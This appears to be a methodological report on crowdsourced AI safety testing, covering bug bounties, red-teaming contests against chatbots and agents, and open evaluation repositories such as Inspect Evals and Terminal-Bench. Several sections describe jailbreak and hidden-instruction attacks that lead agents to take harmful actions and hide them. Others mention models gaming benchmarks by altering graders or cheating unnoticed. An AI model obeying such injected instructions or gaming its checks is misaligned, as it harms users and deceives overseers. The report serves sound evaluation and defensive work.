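AI developers have extended bug bounties to their own models, but some exclude the failures that matter most for safety tests. Google's dedicated AI bounty pays up to $20,000. By the time it launched, people who reported flaws in Google's AI products had already earned more than $430,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The bounty excludes alignment issues, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that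 a model reads). SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI has since launched a bounty for abuse and safety risks.

Anthropic ran a bounty for jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would make the filtered model answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

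This is useful evidence that the filters were hard to defeat, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The bounty paid nothing for finding those refusals, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well, and the bounty result alone made the system look better than it was.

A bounty also depends on the developer's willingness to receive reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind software security, and proposes three changes:

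- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and sort.
- Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

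The third proposal would help a test suite most. Normally only a bounty's sponsor receives the report, and it can fix its own model without telling anyone else. A shared system could turn the same report into a test for every developer's models. But a standard form and a broad scope would make it easier to send the kind of report that overwhelmed curl and Google. The proposal predates the worst of that flood, so anyone who builds such a system now should start with enough paid reviewers.

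### What payment for proof buys

Requiring failures to be reproducible filters out many false reports. For a language model, "reproducible" needs a careful definition, because the same prompt can produce different responses. If a prompt triggers a harmful response 2% of the time, a reviewer who runs it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reject a real failure. Contributors should therefore have to record the exact model version, the settings and how many times they ran the prompt, including runs that didn't show the problem.

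Failures collected from one model can't fairly compare it with others, even if every failure is verified. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each fails 5% of all reasonable prompts, but mostly different ones. A bounty on model A collects 50 prompts that A fails. On those 50, A scores zero and B passes about 47, so B looks far safer. A bounty on B would have produced the opposite result. Splitting the bounty equally between them would make A and B look alike, but an equally safe third model that wasn't targeted would appear safer than both.

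This is the selection problem from the theoretical examples, without any hostile intent. Maintainers can reduce it by recording which model each contributor attacked and leaving that model out of comparisons on those items. They could also commission new items on the same topics as the failures, without looking at how any model responds.

Rewards don't spread effort evenly either. Of the first 69 rewards that curl paid, 25 went to one person. That is fine for fixing software, since each fix helps everyone, but it would leave a test suite lopsided. A maintainer who wants Hausa prompts or tests of medical advice has to offer money specifically for those. Paying for matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would also correct the bias towards models that refuse too much.

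The sponsor's role as judge is harder to fix. Like a software maker in the CVE programme, a developer has a reason to play down its own failures, and in a bounty a narrow scope or a low severity rating also saves it money. Publishing decisions helps because outsiders can see whether the team rejects good reports. Stenberg wants curl to disclose every report, including the wrong ones, once the team has dealt with it (Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*). A suite that compares rival developers could still take their money if someone independent sets the scope and decides who gets paid.

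Bug bounties don't suit some kinds of harmful behaviour at all. A chatbot might gradually encourage a lonely person's delusions over several weeks, or give slightly worse advice to one group of people than to another. No single response proves either problem. Showing the second might take thousands of paired prompts and a statistical comparison, which is more work than a person would do for the chance of a reward. Grants or contracts that pay for the work regardless of the result would suit these cases better, and would also give researchers a reason to report that a model behaved well.

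## Operating record: crowdsourced red-teaming events

Red teaming means attacking a system as an opponent would, to find out how it fails. A crowdsourced event invites the public to do this and usually ranks the entrants. It lasts a few days or weeks, unlike a standing bug bounty. The organisers choose the target models, decide what counts as a success, and can later turn successful attacks into test items.

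In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took turns trying to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. Adversarial Nibbler applied the idea to image generators. These already handled many openly violent requests, according to Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, so the project looked for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images. Later contests have collected far more attacks than anyone could read, so filtering the attacks is at least as important as creating them.

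### How 42,329 attacks became 4,216 tests

The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge ran from 20 March to 19 April 2026 on Zindi, a website for data-science contests, with support from the GSMA, a trade body for mobile phone operators. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team of up to four, and the top five shared $5,000, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026). Entrants uploaded files of attacks, each of which had to include a prompt in an African language, an English translation, the model's response, and labels for the type of risk and the technique.

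An organiser, meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, describes five steps:

1. A format check removed attacks with missing labels or with languages or models that the contest did not support.
2. Software that compares meaning across languages removed repeats within a file, slight variations across files and copies of the sample entry.
3. Several language models scored each attack out of 20. They considered whether it was valid, whether the response showed a real failure, whether the labels were right, and whether the attack was non-trivial and specific to the culture. The judges included Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, with Claude Sonnet to settle disagreements.
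4. The organisers ran the attacks again and kept those that reliably produced the unsafe behaviour.
5. For the ranking, they counted only the strongest file from each person or team.

The organisers' account does not give the number of attacks removed at each step, except that the second removed "thousands". Much of the roughly 90% drop from submitted attacks to finished tests may come from people uploading the same work again. The 320 participants sent in 4,010 files, or about 12 each, and many were revisions of earlier ones. An average file held 10.6 attacks. The finished collection includes work from 307 of the participants and has 13.7 tests per contributor, so it is about the size of one larger-than-average file from each person. These totals don't show whether the filters were strict or lenient. Counts for each step would help, as would planting a few dozen deliberately bad attacks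 to see how many got through.

Some of the early entries may have been invented. Four days into the contest, the organisers stopped rewarding duplicates and began scoring how believable each response was (meganomaly, 2026, *Scoring Update*). One entrant replied that a made-up model response had already passed the automatic evaluator. Another, Koleshjr, argued that the organisers should run every prompt on their own servers, because otherwise they were judging text that entrants could edit. This was the right remedy, because a well-written forgery will pass a plausibility check but is unlikely to reappear when someone else runs the prompt.

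Zindi bans multiple accounts but asks only the top winners for proof of identity, which mainly protects the prize money. Someone could plant bad tests under several names and avoid the check by staying out of the top places.

### What counts as reproducing a failure

Whether a result counts as reliable can depend on the software version, numerical precision and randomness setting, because these can change a model's response. In the discussion under *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (meganomaly, 2026), an entrant asked the organisers which they would use for the re-runs but got no reply there.

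In *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, the entrant Yehoshua (2026) describes testing attacks on compressed copies of two target models, with settings chosen to make refusals less likely. Yehoshua counted an attack as confirmed if it worked in at least two of three runs. Of the 15 attacks, 12 worked every time. The rule is weak because an attack that works 30% of the time would still pass 22% of the time, and repeating the three runs five times would give it a 70% chance of passing at least once. Organisers can prevent such repeated testing by fixing the number of runs in advance and doing them only once.

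A more basic problem is that some of the listed target models were not built to answer requests. For Akan, a language spoken mainly in Ghana, Zindi listed only Ghana-NLP's *abena-base-akuapem-twi-cased*. Its page classes it as a "Fill-Mask" model, meaning that it guesses missing words in a sentence. Yet GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* puts Akan at 3.2% of the finished collection, or about 135 tests. For seven other languages, including Wolof and Shona, Zindi listed *AfroLM* (2022), which also learned by filling in blanks. Entrants may have used other models, but the organisers' account does not explain how these tests passed the re-run. Anyone who uses the collection should check these tests first.

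### What the scoring rewards

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run larger contests against agents. In spring 2025, entrants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. A later contest focused on instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email. An attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

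| | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 | African challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 320 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Attacks | 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 successful | 271,588 attempts, 8,648 successful | 42,329 submitted as successes |
| Judges | Models, with appeals to government experts | Programs and a model | Several models |
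| Limit on repetition | Five tests per model and scenario | Exact copies removed; nine tests per model and scenario | Near-duplicates removed by meaning |
| Tests kept | 4,700 | 2,679 | 4,216 |
| Release | Private leaderboard planned | Evaluation software and 95 attacks | Whole collection |

The first Gray Swan contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to defeat a model. Such prizes favour entrants who find one working method and reuse it everywhere. The organisers found groups of almost identical attacks that had worked in at least five scenarios and against at least two models. One template, in which only the harmful request needed to change, succeeded in 45–58% of scenarios against three Google models. The 62,000 successes therefore include far fewer independent discoveries, and the design effect of the repetition could be large.

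Removing exact copies does little to reduce the number of attacks that repeat one idea. Dziemian and colleagues found copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the attacks, and changing one character gives an attack a new fingerprint. Their limit of nine tests for each model and scenario helps more, although all nine could still be versions of one idea.

The African challenge rewarded variety directly, with diversity making up 20% of the final score, alongside quality (55%), reproducibility (15%) and effort (10%). Uploading more files did not help. Entrants still had reason to work on whatever affected the evaluator's scores. Some complained that real failures were losing marks for grammar and formatting, and one said that files with unusual characters had scored zero.

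Comparing meanings is a better way to find duplicates, but it can delete useful tests. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests in seven African languages, includes translated pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In one pair, the first request is for a guide to cheating in online exams and the second is for a guide to getting an edge in them. The wording is nearly the same, but a model should refuse the first and answer the second. A filter could easily discard one as a duplicate, and if it discards the harmless request, the collection loses evidence of whether a model refuses too much. Maintainers should never merge two items that have different correct verdicts.

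In August 2025, OpenAI launched a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download. According to Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025), the prize pool was $500,000 and the flaws had to be "novel". Each entry could describe up to five distinct issues, with a detailed report that let others reproduce them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. More than 5,900 people took part, and MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the field at over 600. If 600 entries had each described five issues, the judges would have had 3,000 findings to assess, compared with 42,329 attacks in the African challenge.

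A strict limit makes careful review feasible and discourages repetition. It works better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how often each kind happens, because measurement requires several independent tests of each. A maintainer could first run a contest like OpenAI's, then commission more tests of each flaw it uncovers.

### Tests that exist because a model failed them

All these contests keep only the attacks that worked, which creates the same selection problem as a bounty on one model. How much this distorts scores depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are.

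Suppose models A and B each fail a share p of all the prompts that entrants might write, and the correlation between their failures is r. Among the prompts that A fails, B fails a share p + r(1 − p). If p is 5% and the failures are unrelated, B fails 5% of the tests collected from A. If r is 0.3, B fails 33.5% of them. B is equally safe in both cases, so its score on these tests mostly measures how similar its failures are to A's.

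If a third model, C, fails 10% of all prompts and its failures are unrelated to A's, it will also fail 10% of the collected tests. C will then look more than three times as safe as a model that is similar to A and actually twice as safe as C.

The tests in the African collection probably come mainly from two models. Zindi listed one small model for Swahili and one model, N-ATLaS, for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and these four languages account for 78% of the tests. If entrants mostly attacked the listed models, a good result on the collection shows that a chatbot lacks those two models' weaknesses, but does not measure how often it would cause harm in ordinary use. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* notes that the organisers published no failure rates or ranking of models, which avoided one misuse of the collection.

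Gray Swan's public data are a more extreme example. The company released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but had not transferred to any closed model in the contest. This was a sensible precaution, because the attacks are unlikely to help anyone attack a commercial product. But because they were selected this way, the closed models from the contest should score almost perfectly on them. The company shared each developer's data with that developer and gave the full set to two government institutes, so outsiders who want a fair comparison have to ask for an evaluation on the private tests.

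The bias is not always so strong. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on two models that were not included in it, and attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. In *TukaBench*, contributors wrote 343 prompts, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5.2 did not readily refuse. GPT-5.2 still gave harmful answers to 9.3% of the English prompts, the lowest rate among the nine models shown for that set, although this filter could have made it look unusually unsafe. The filter seems to have removed prompts that were easy for every model, rather than selecting prompts that exploit weaknesses specific to GPT-5.2.

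Maintainers can limit the damage by taking the same number of tests from each target model. Gray Swan's first collection came close to this, with 4,700 of a possible 4,840 tests. The second has 2,679 of a possible 4,797, because few or no attacks succeeded against some models in some scenarios. More of its tests therefore came from attacks on weak models, and a new model that shares their faults will do worse than one with different faults.

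The raw success rates from these contests are also hard to interpret. In the late-2025 event, they ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The true limit may be higher, because a more skilled or patient attacker could do better than the entrants.

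The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that entrants could not avoid the models with the best reputations. Entrants could still change targets freely, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, when entrants had already learned what worked, which may also have raised its failure rate.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan has since repeated the hidden-instruction contest, with rounds through August 2026. New rounds add new models and attacks, which keeps the tests from becoming outdated. Scores from different rounds can be compared directly only if some tests stay the same.

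### How well model judges agree with native speakers

*TukaBench* offers the best evidence on the kind of judging that the African challenge used. Akinode and colleagues collected 1,500 responses from five models to 50 prompts in each of six languages. Three native speakers of each language labelled every response in that language as harmful, a refusal, or neither, which usually meant the model had misunderstood. The table shows how often three model judges agreed with the native speakers' majority label.

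| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

These figures only approximate error rates, because native speakers make mistakes too, and confusing a refusal with a misunderstanding matters little in a contest judged only on whether an attack worked. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the hardest cases, the responses that the three people each labeled differently. The published percentages imply that the researchers dropped about one Amharic response in eight, at least for four of the five models, but only one Swahili response in 25.

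Using several judges improves accuracy only modestly. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and probably less often if they made some of the same mistakes. The African challenge used different judges and a different rubric, so its error rate could be higher or lower. Re-running an attack does not remove judging errors, because a person or an automated judge still has to decide whether the new response is harmful.

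A model can also appear safe because it misunderstands a request. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the share of responses that were neither harmful nor refusals rose from 6% in English to 20% in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, while harmful answers barely changed, from 16% to 17%. The models often failed to engage with the request, and a newer version that understands it might comply. Grading only for harm would miss this problem and show almost no difference between the languages. A suite in these languages needs a separate label for misunderstanding, and some harmless requests to test whether the model can follow the language.

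### Who should decide what is harmful

Local knowledge can change whether a reviewer judges an answer harmful, even when everyone understands the words. After Akinode and colleagues adapted 100 English prompts to African settings, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers to the English versions rose from 3% to 23%. They attribute such increases to the cultural setting, but part of the rise may have occurred because adaptation can change what a prompt asks. The exam prompt, for example, became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. A parent or a journalist might reasonably ask that, and a general answer could be useful. Someone who knows the Ugandan school system is better placed than a foreign reviewer or a model to judge whether a particular answer would help someone cheat.

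Such disputes involve two questions. The first is whether the model understood the prompt and gave the requested help. This is largely factual, and a majority of competent native speakers can usually settle it. The second is whether giving that help is wrong. The answer may depend on local law, religion or politics, and people in the same country may disagree for good reasons, so maintainers could use a "disputed" tag like CVE's and record how the votes divided. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* similarly recommends harm categories based on local experience and separate results for each language.

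The people involved in a contest are poor judges of its disputes because entrants want prizes, developers want their models to pass, and organisers want a large collection to announce. Gray Swan's first contest sent appeals to experts at the British and American government AI institutes, which was a clear improvement, though the British institute was also a sponsor. Sending appeals to government experts would work less well for a Hausa prompt about a local election, because the experts may not know the language and a government may have a stake in the answer.

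Participants in smaller regional events might make better arbiters. An Asia-Pacific exercise in late 2024 brought together 54 people from academic and research institutions in nine countries, according to *Red Teaming for Trust*. The next exercise in the series, run by the Singaporean regulator IMDA, drew more than 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). A group that size could not write tens of thousands of attacks, but it could hear appeals and check random samples in its members' languages.

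The African challenge's organisers said during the contest that people would do the final evaluation, but their later account describes model judges and mentions no human reviewers. Human review of the finished collection would have been affordable. If three native speakers each spent two minutes per test, reviewing all 4,216 tests would take about 420 hours in total. At $12 an hour, that would cost roughly $5,000, the same as the prize money.

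## Operating record: AI test repositories open to contributors

Maintainers of an open repository have to keep every test they accept working, whereas a contest can end once its collection is published. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, is the closest existing equivalent to a crowdsourced safety suite. It accepted code from outsiders for two years, then stopped because fully checking every submission had become too much work.

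### Inspect Evals as a shared codebase

Inspect AI is free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for running tests on language models. Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for it, according to the collection's *About the Register*. AISI developed Inspect Evals with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact. Arcadia Impact dates the collection's official launch to November 2024. Each entry, called an evaluation, is usually a whole published test suite rewritten to run on Inspect AI. One example is AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks.

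The volunteers therefore mostly contributed new code for existing tests. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* favours suites from major laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known evaluation organisations, and generally excludes unpublished tests designed by individuals. This kept out a lot of weak material, but it also meant the library relied on the original publishers to have written sound tests.

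By mid-2025 the library had more than 70 evaluations. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained it, organised volunteers into five-week groups in which one technical manager supervised five to ten engineers. Before coding, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the scope, the scoring and how to verify the result, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. Volunteers then worked in pairs and ran each other's code on part of the data.

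Every contribution, including those from outside the groups, also had to pass automated tests. Someone then read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the items. Reading the logs can reveal a broken tool that makes models fail, or a shortcut that lets them pass without doing the task.

Finally, the maintainers compared scores from the new code with published ones. If a model's score differed from the published one by more than 5%, someone had to find out why. Such differences were fairly common, because the original researchers often hadn't published their exact settings. The maintainers of the open repository lm-evaluation-harness also ask contributors to compare their results with published ones.

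A 5% limit is unreliable on a small sample. Suppose it means five percentage points, the published score is 50%, and a contributor runs 100 items. A perfect copy would fail about 27% of the time by chance, and a faulty copy with a true score of 42% would pass about 30% of the time. The limit works better on a full suite of 1,000 items, where a perfect copy would almost never fail.

Even on a full suite, this comparison only shows that the new code behaves like the old code. A faithful copy of SWE-bench Verified would pass with all of its unfair checks, and correcting them could move the score outside the limit. Maintainers who use this method need a separate way to record faults in the original suite.

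### Why it stopped accepting code

In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked private donors for $50,000 to keep the project going. The library had grown to more than 90 evaluations, and its users included METR, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to pay for three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but the new contract covered only 1.2. Arcadia Impact expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly.

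Applicants for funding have reason to stress a shortage, but this request also describes embarrassing problems. Users at AISI and CAISI reported that they didn't fully trust the library's code and ran their own checks. They had found crashes, badly configured tools and models that cheated unnoticed to gain points. Donors funded the request, but the money covered only September to November.

Sharing one codebase also meant that all the evaluations depended on the same outside software, so an update that one needed could break another. A new version of a Hugging Face library stopped some from working. Others could keep running but behave differently, which is worse because people may not notice that the scores have changed.

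By May 2026 the library had more than 120 evaluations. Its maintainers concluded that they couldn't check all new code thoroughly without making submission unreasonably slow, and on 8 May they stopped accepting new evaluations into the codebase. They cited Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers. Helm's shared collection of packages also grew too large to maintain, and its developers replaced it with a searchable index of packages that others host.

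At first, the library still accepted bug fixes from outsiders. By the release of 23 November 2026, it accepted code changes only from people it had approved in advance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else who finds a fault has to describe it and upload a log that shows it. Maintainers can check a log faster than they can review a stranger's code, but they then have to write the fix themselves, even if the person who reported the fault already has one.

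### How the register works

Since May 2026, people who want to share an evaluation have kept the code in their own repository and asked Inspect Evals to list it. The listing is a short file with the title, a description, the people responsible and the address of a specific commit (a saved state of the code). A user downloads that commit and runs it separately from other evaluations, so a change to one can't break the rest.

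An ordinary program runs a first set of checks on each request to add or change a listing, and Anthropic's model Claude then runs a second.

| Check | Made by | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The request adds no more than ten entries | Program | Blocked |
| The file has the right format, the repository is public and the commit exists | Program | Blocked |
| No existing evaluation or task has the same name | Program | Blocked |
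| The task exists, has a dataset and a grader, and matches its description | Claude | Blocked unless a maintainer overrides |
| The code does not steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run commands unsafely | Claude | Blocked unless a maintainer overrides |
| No existing evaluation has a similar name or title | Claude | Warning only |

Contributors can appeal to the maintainers if they think a check is wrong. The different rules for overrides make sense because a program's check that a commit exists can hardly be wrong, while a model can easily flag harmless code as an attack. Maintainers should require a second person to approve overrides of security findings.

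Claude reviews the code again whenever someone moves a listing to a new commit, so a contributor can't get harmless code approved and then replace it with unreviewed code. Changing only the reported results doesn't trigger a new review, but a person still has to accept the change.

The security check matters because users run the listed code on their own machines. No published figures show how often the check catches malicious code, and the model that acted as security reviewer in Roesner and Kohno's experiment approved a harmful change. An attacker could also use comments in the code to try to persuade Claude to approve it. Maintainers could measure the catch rate by submitting harmless imitations of attacks, and users should run the code on an isolated machine in any case.

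The duplicate checks compare only names, so two evaluations containing the same items under different titles would both pass. The limit of ten entries per request keeps each request small enough to review, but someone could send several. None of the checks covers whether the answers are right or whether the grader recognises a refusal.

A fixed commit also covers only the code in that repository. If the code downloads a dataset when it runs, the items can change while the commit stays the same. Inspect Evals requires contributors to fix the versions of such files too, but does not check this automatically. An owner can delete the repository, which would leave a listing that nobody can run. Abandoned repositories will probably be common, since Solanke classified the code of most safety benchmarks as stale.

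### Who checks quality now

The old standards for scope, validity and scoring are now only advice in the register, so individuals can list tests that the library would have rejected. This could bring in tests in neglected languages and subjects, which a rule favouring famous laboratories tends to exclude, but it will probably bring in more bad tests too.

Inspect Evals plans to show users how well each entry follows the repository's quality guidelines, but not to use most of the results to block anything. Users will have to decide which faults matter for their purposes. For example, a company deciding whether to release a model should care about a noisy grader, though a researcher who wants an example to adapt may not.

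Leaving checks to users can duplicate a lot of work. If a thorough check takes ten hours and 20 teams each check the same evaluation, they spend 200 hours on work that one central reviewer could do in ten. Central review saves no time when only one team uses an evaluation. Maintainers could therefore review only the few entries that many teams use or that companies cite in safety reports, and label the rest as unreviewed.

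The planned quality scores could also mislead. Inspect Evals is considering a single combined score, but automatic checks are better at judging whether code is tidy than whether a test is sound. A polished but unsound test could therefore score well, much as hoaxes got past Wikipedia's patrollers. A checklist that shows separately whether the code runs and whether two experts agreed with the answers would be harder to misread.

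### Collections that reject most submissions

Other projects kept central review and accepted far fewer tests. The best-known early example is BIG-bench, a general language-model test from 2022. About 450 contributors wrote its 204 tasks and submitted each one as a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository. Reviewers discussed each task in public before accepting it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of this process for *SkillsBench*, a benchmark that measures whether "Skills", folders of written instructions and tools, help agents with professional work. They interviewed prospective contributors about their ideas, and 142 people submitted 400 complete tasks. The current collection has 87 tasks, or 22% of the number submitted.

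Each submission had to pass four automated checks before a person reviewed it:

1. The required files are present and in the right format.
2. The contributor's reference solution passes every test in the grader.
3. A person wrote the instructions, according to both an AI-text detector and a human reviewer.
4. The Skill does not contain the answer, for example as an exact command or an expected result.

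Li and colleagues require people to write the instructions because those written by a language model may share the biases of the models being tested and often lack the detail of real work. Contributors may use a model to improve the wording, but a person must make the final changes. The researchers describe the released instructions as 100% human-written. Wikipedia's editors have found that neither detectors nor readers can reliably tell whether text is human-written, so the figure means only that every task passed the check.

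At least one maintainer then spent 30 minutes or more on each task that had passed. Maintainers rejected toy data, unrealistic scenarios, faulty Skills and tasks that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut, such as editing the input. By the researchers' estimates, 81 of the 87 accepted tasks would take a specialist more than an hour, so a reviewer who spends only 30 minutes can't do one independently and has to rely on the contributor's solution. That solution proves the task is possible, but not that the grader would accept a different correct answer.

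Maintainers also rejected tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. This rule affects the main result, that Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. If maintainers had dropped, hypothetically, 40 such tasks, putting them back would reduce the average gain to about 11 points. Keeping only the items that separate one model from another in a safety suite would likewise make the models look more different than they are.

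Contributors to Terminal-Bench, a series of tests for agents that work through a computer's command line, are asked to get an idea approved before they build anything. Published figures for each stage are available for Terminal-Bench-Science, the series' collection of scientific tasks.

| Collection | Stage | Number | Accepted tasks as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Complete tasks submitted | 400 | 22% |
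| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Proposals | 920 | 8% |
| | Approved proposals | 464 | 15% |
| | Pull requests | 386 | 18% |

Reviewers rejected or had not approved 456 proposals, so nobody had to build a task for about half of the ideas. For each task that someone built, a specialist in the field assessed the science, a technical reviewer inspected the grader, and a third person made a final quality check. The first release contains 70 tasks.

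These acceptance rates don't show how many submissions were wrong, because Terminal-Bench-Science also rejects sound tasks that leading models already solve easily, and some of the other pull requests may still be under review. Counts by reason for rejection would be much more useful to other maintainers. If most rejections are for easy tasks, better advice to contributors would help, but if most are for broken graders, contributors need better tools for testing graders.

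Both projects ask for demanding tasks that take specialists hours to write and check. A refusal test may be a single sentence, so a safety suite could accept a larger share of its submissions. Reviewers would still need to agree on what a safe response is, which they can't determine from a reference solution.

### How Terminal-Bench reviews a task

In March 2026, Terminal-Bench asked for tasks drawn from real paid work that current models mostly can't do, aiming to collect 100 for version 3.0. That version came out in July with 74 tasks. Contributors got public credit for each accepted task, but the project advertised no payment. It ranks contributors by how many of their tasks it accepted, which encourages them to submit more, though strict review limits the harm from this incentive.

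Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the project's reviewers, describes the review in detail. After checks on the files, an automated reviewer applies 35 criteria, such as whether an agent could work out from the instructions alone what the grader requires. The reference solution must score 1, and an agent that does nothing must score 0. This second requirement is easy to check and catches graders that pass everything. It would also be useful for refusal tests, where an empty response can look safe because it contains no harmful text.

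Next, leading agents attempt the task, and reviewers read the records to see whether failures come from lack of ability or unclear instructions. Other agents are told to cheat, for example by reading the test files or altering the grader. If one succeeds, the task usually goes back to its author to be fixed. Maintainers then go through several rounds of changes with the author before accepting the task.

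Version 3.0 also runs the agent and the grader in separate environments, as Terminal-Bench explains. When the agent finishes, the system copies its files to the grader's environment. This separation removes the design fault that BenchJack exploited in benchmarks that ran both in the same environment. The saved files also let maintainers correct a grader and apply it to old results without paying to run the agents again.

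### What the review missed

A month later, Terminal-Bench released version 4.0, which removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Terminal-Bench gives the reasons for the removals:

- All the latest models solved the task every time (2 tasks).
- Models refused to do it (2).
- A solution was available online (2).
- The task had a fault in quality or compatibility that nobody had resolved (2).

The 19 repairs fixed unclear or mistaken instructions, unreliable environments and faulty graders. Including the two unresolved tasks, 21 of the original 74 (28%) had faults that were found soon after release. This is close to the error rates that auditors found in parts of Humanity's Last Exam, although Terminal-Bench had a much more thorough admission review. More of Terminal-Bench's faults may have been found partly because the search was more thorough, and the two definitions of a fault differ. But even very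 strict admission doesn't remove the need for later review.

Reviewers found some of these faults only when they studied the whole collection. Snorkel AI's reviewer checked whether the hardest tasks in version 3.0 were possible and found a few that weren't, although they had passed every earlier check. Some had instructions that didn't match what the grader checked, and others had time limits too short for the work. The maintainers then gave every task a limit of eight hours.

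Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how to treat old results. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, users must rerun the agents on the tests. If the second changes, only the graders have changed, so users can regrade saved work. If the third changes, old results remain valid. A safety suite could adopt this system directly.

Two of the reasons for removing tasks would be wrong for a safety suite. Terminal-Bench measures ability, so a task that every model solves no longer helps rank them. But a safety test that every current model passes can still catch a future model that fails. Dropping such tests would also raise the average failure rate even if no model had become less safe. A refusal gets in the way of measuring ability, but it may be the behaviour a safety test is meant to measure.

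Terminal-Bench's sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks, and Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models. The project does its triage and repairs in public, so outsiders can look for favouritism.

### Refusing code altogether

OpenAI's open Evals repository, which dates from January 2023, avoided the dangers of contributed code by not accepting it. Contributors could instead submit data and a settings file with instructions for a model to grade the responses, according to a May 2025 snapshot on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. This makes review safer and simpler, but it rules out most agent tests, which need code to create the files, websites or accounts that the agent will use.

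OpenAI once offered early access to GPT-4 to people who contributed high-quality tests. By May 2025, 447 people had changed the repository, but the latest change was from December 2024, and 145 issues were open. Star History's *openai/evals* (2026) recorded no updates in the week of 22 November 2026, though the repository had almost 4,000 more bookmarks than in May 2025. The repository seems to have become largely inactive, although OpenAI had not formally closed it in 2025. New users may take its popularity as a sign that someone still maintains the tests.

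OpenAI's hosted Evals platform, where customers ran their own tests, is a separate product. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would retire the platform, and its *Deprecations* page lists 30 November as the planned shutdown date. OpenAI (2026) advises customers to recreate their tests in Promptfoo, an open-source tool, and to recheck any model grader because scores may differ. If a suite depends on one company's platform, its scores can therefore stop being comparable even if its items never change.

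The repository's terms also let OpenAI use contributed data to improve its services, and OpenAI staff consulted the tests when planning new models. This gives contributors a direct way to report a weakness. But once a developer has worked on a set of tests, a better score on them is weak evidence that its models behave better in general. An independent suite needs terms that keep at least some of its items away from the developers whose models it tests.

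### Review at a conference

Many new test collections first appear as papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference with a track for evaluations and datasets. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) require each dataset to have a machine-readable description, in a format called Croissant, that covers known biases, limitations, sensitive information and intended uses. Reviewers must be able to open the data without asking its authors personally, except where an established procedure controls access for ethical reasons. If the main contribution is a working tool, the authors must also supply the code.

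A program checks the links and required fields, but reviewers have to judge the contents. They also have to assess validity, meaning which claims the data can support and under what assumptions. No check in the Inspect Evals register requires contributors to address this. A suite's maintainers could ask contributors to state those claims and assumptions with every submission, so that reviewers would know whether a refusal test is meant to measure behaviour in one language, on one subject or in general.

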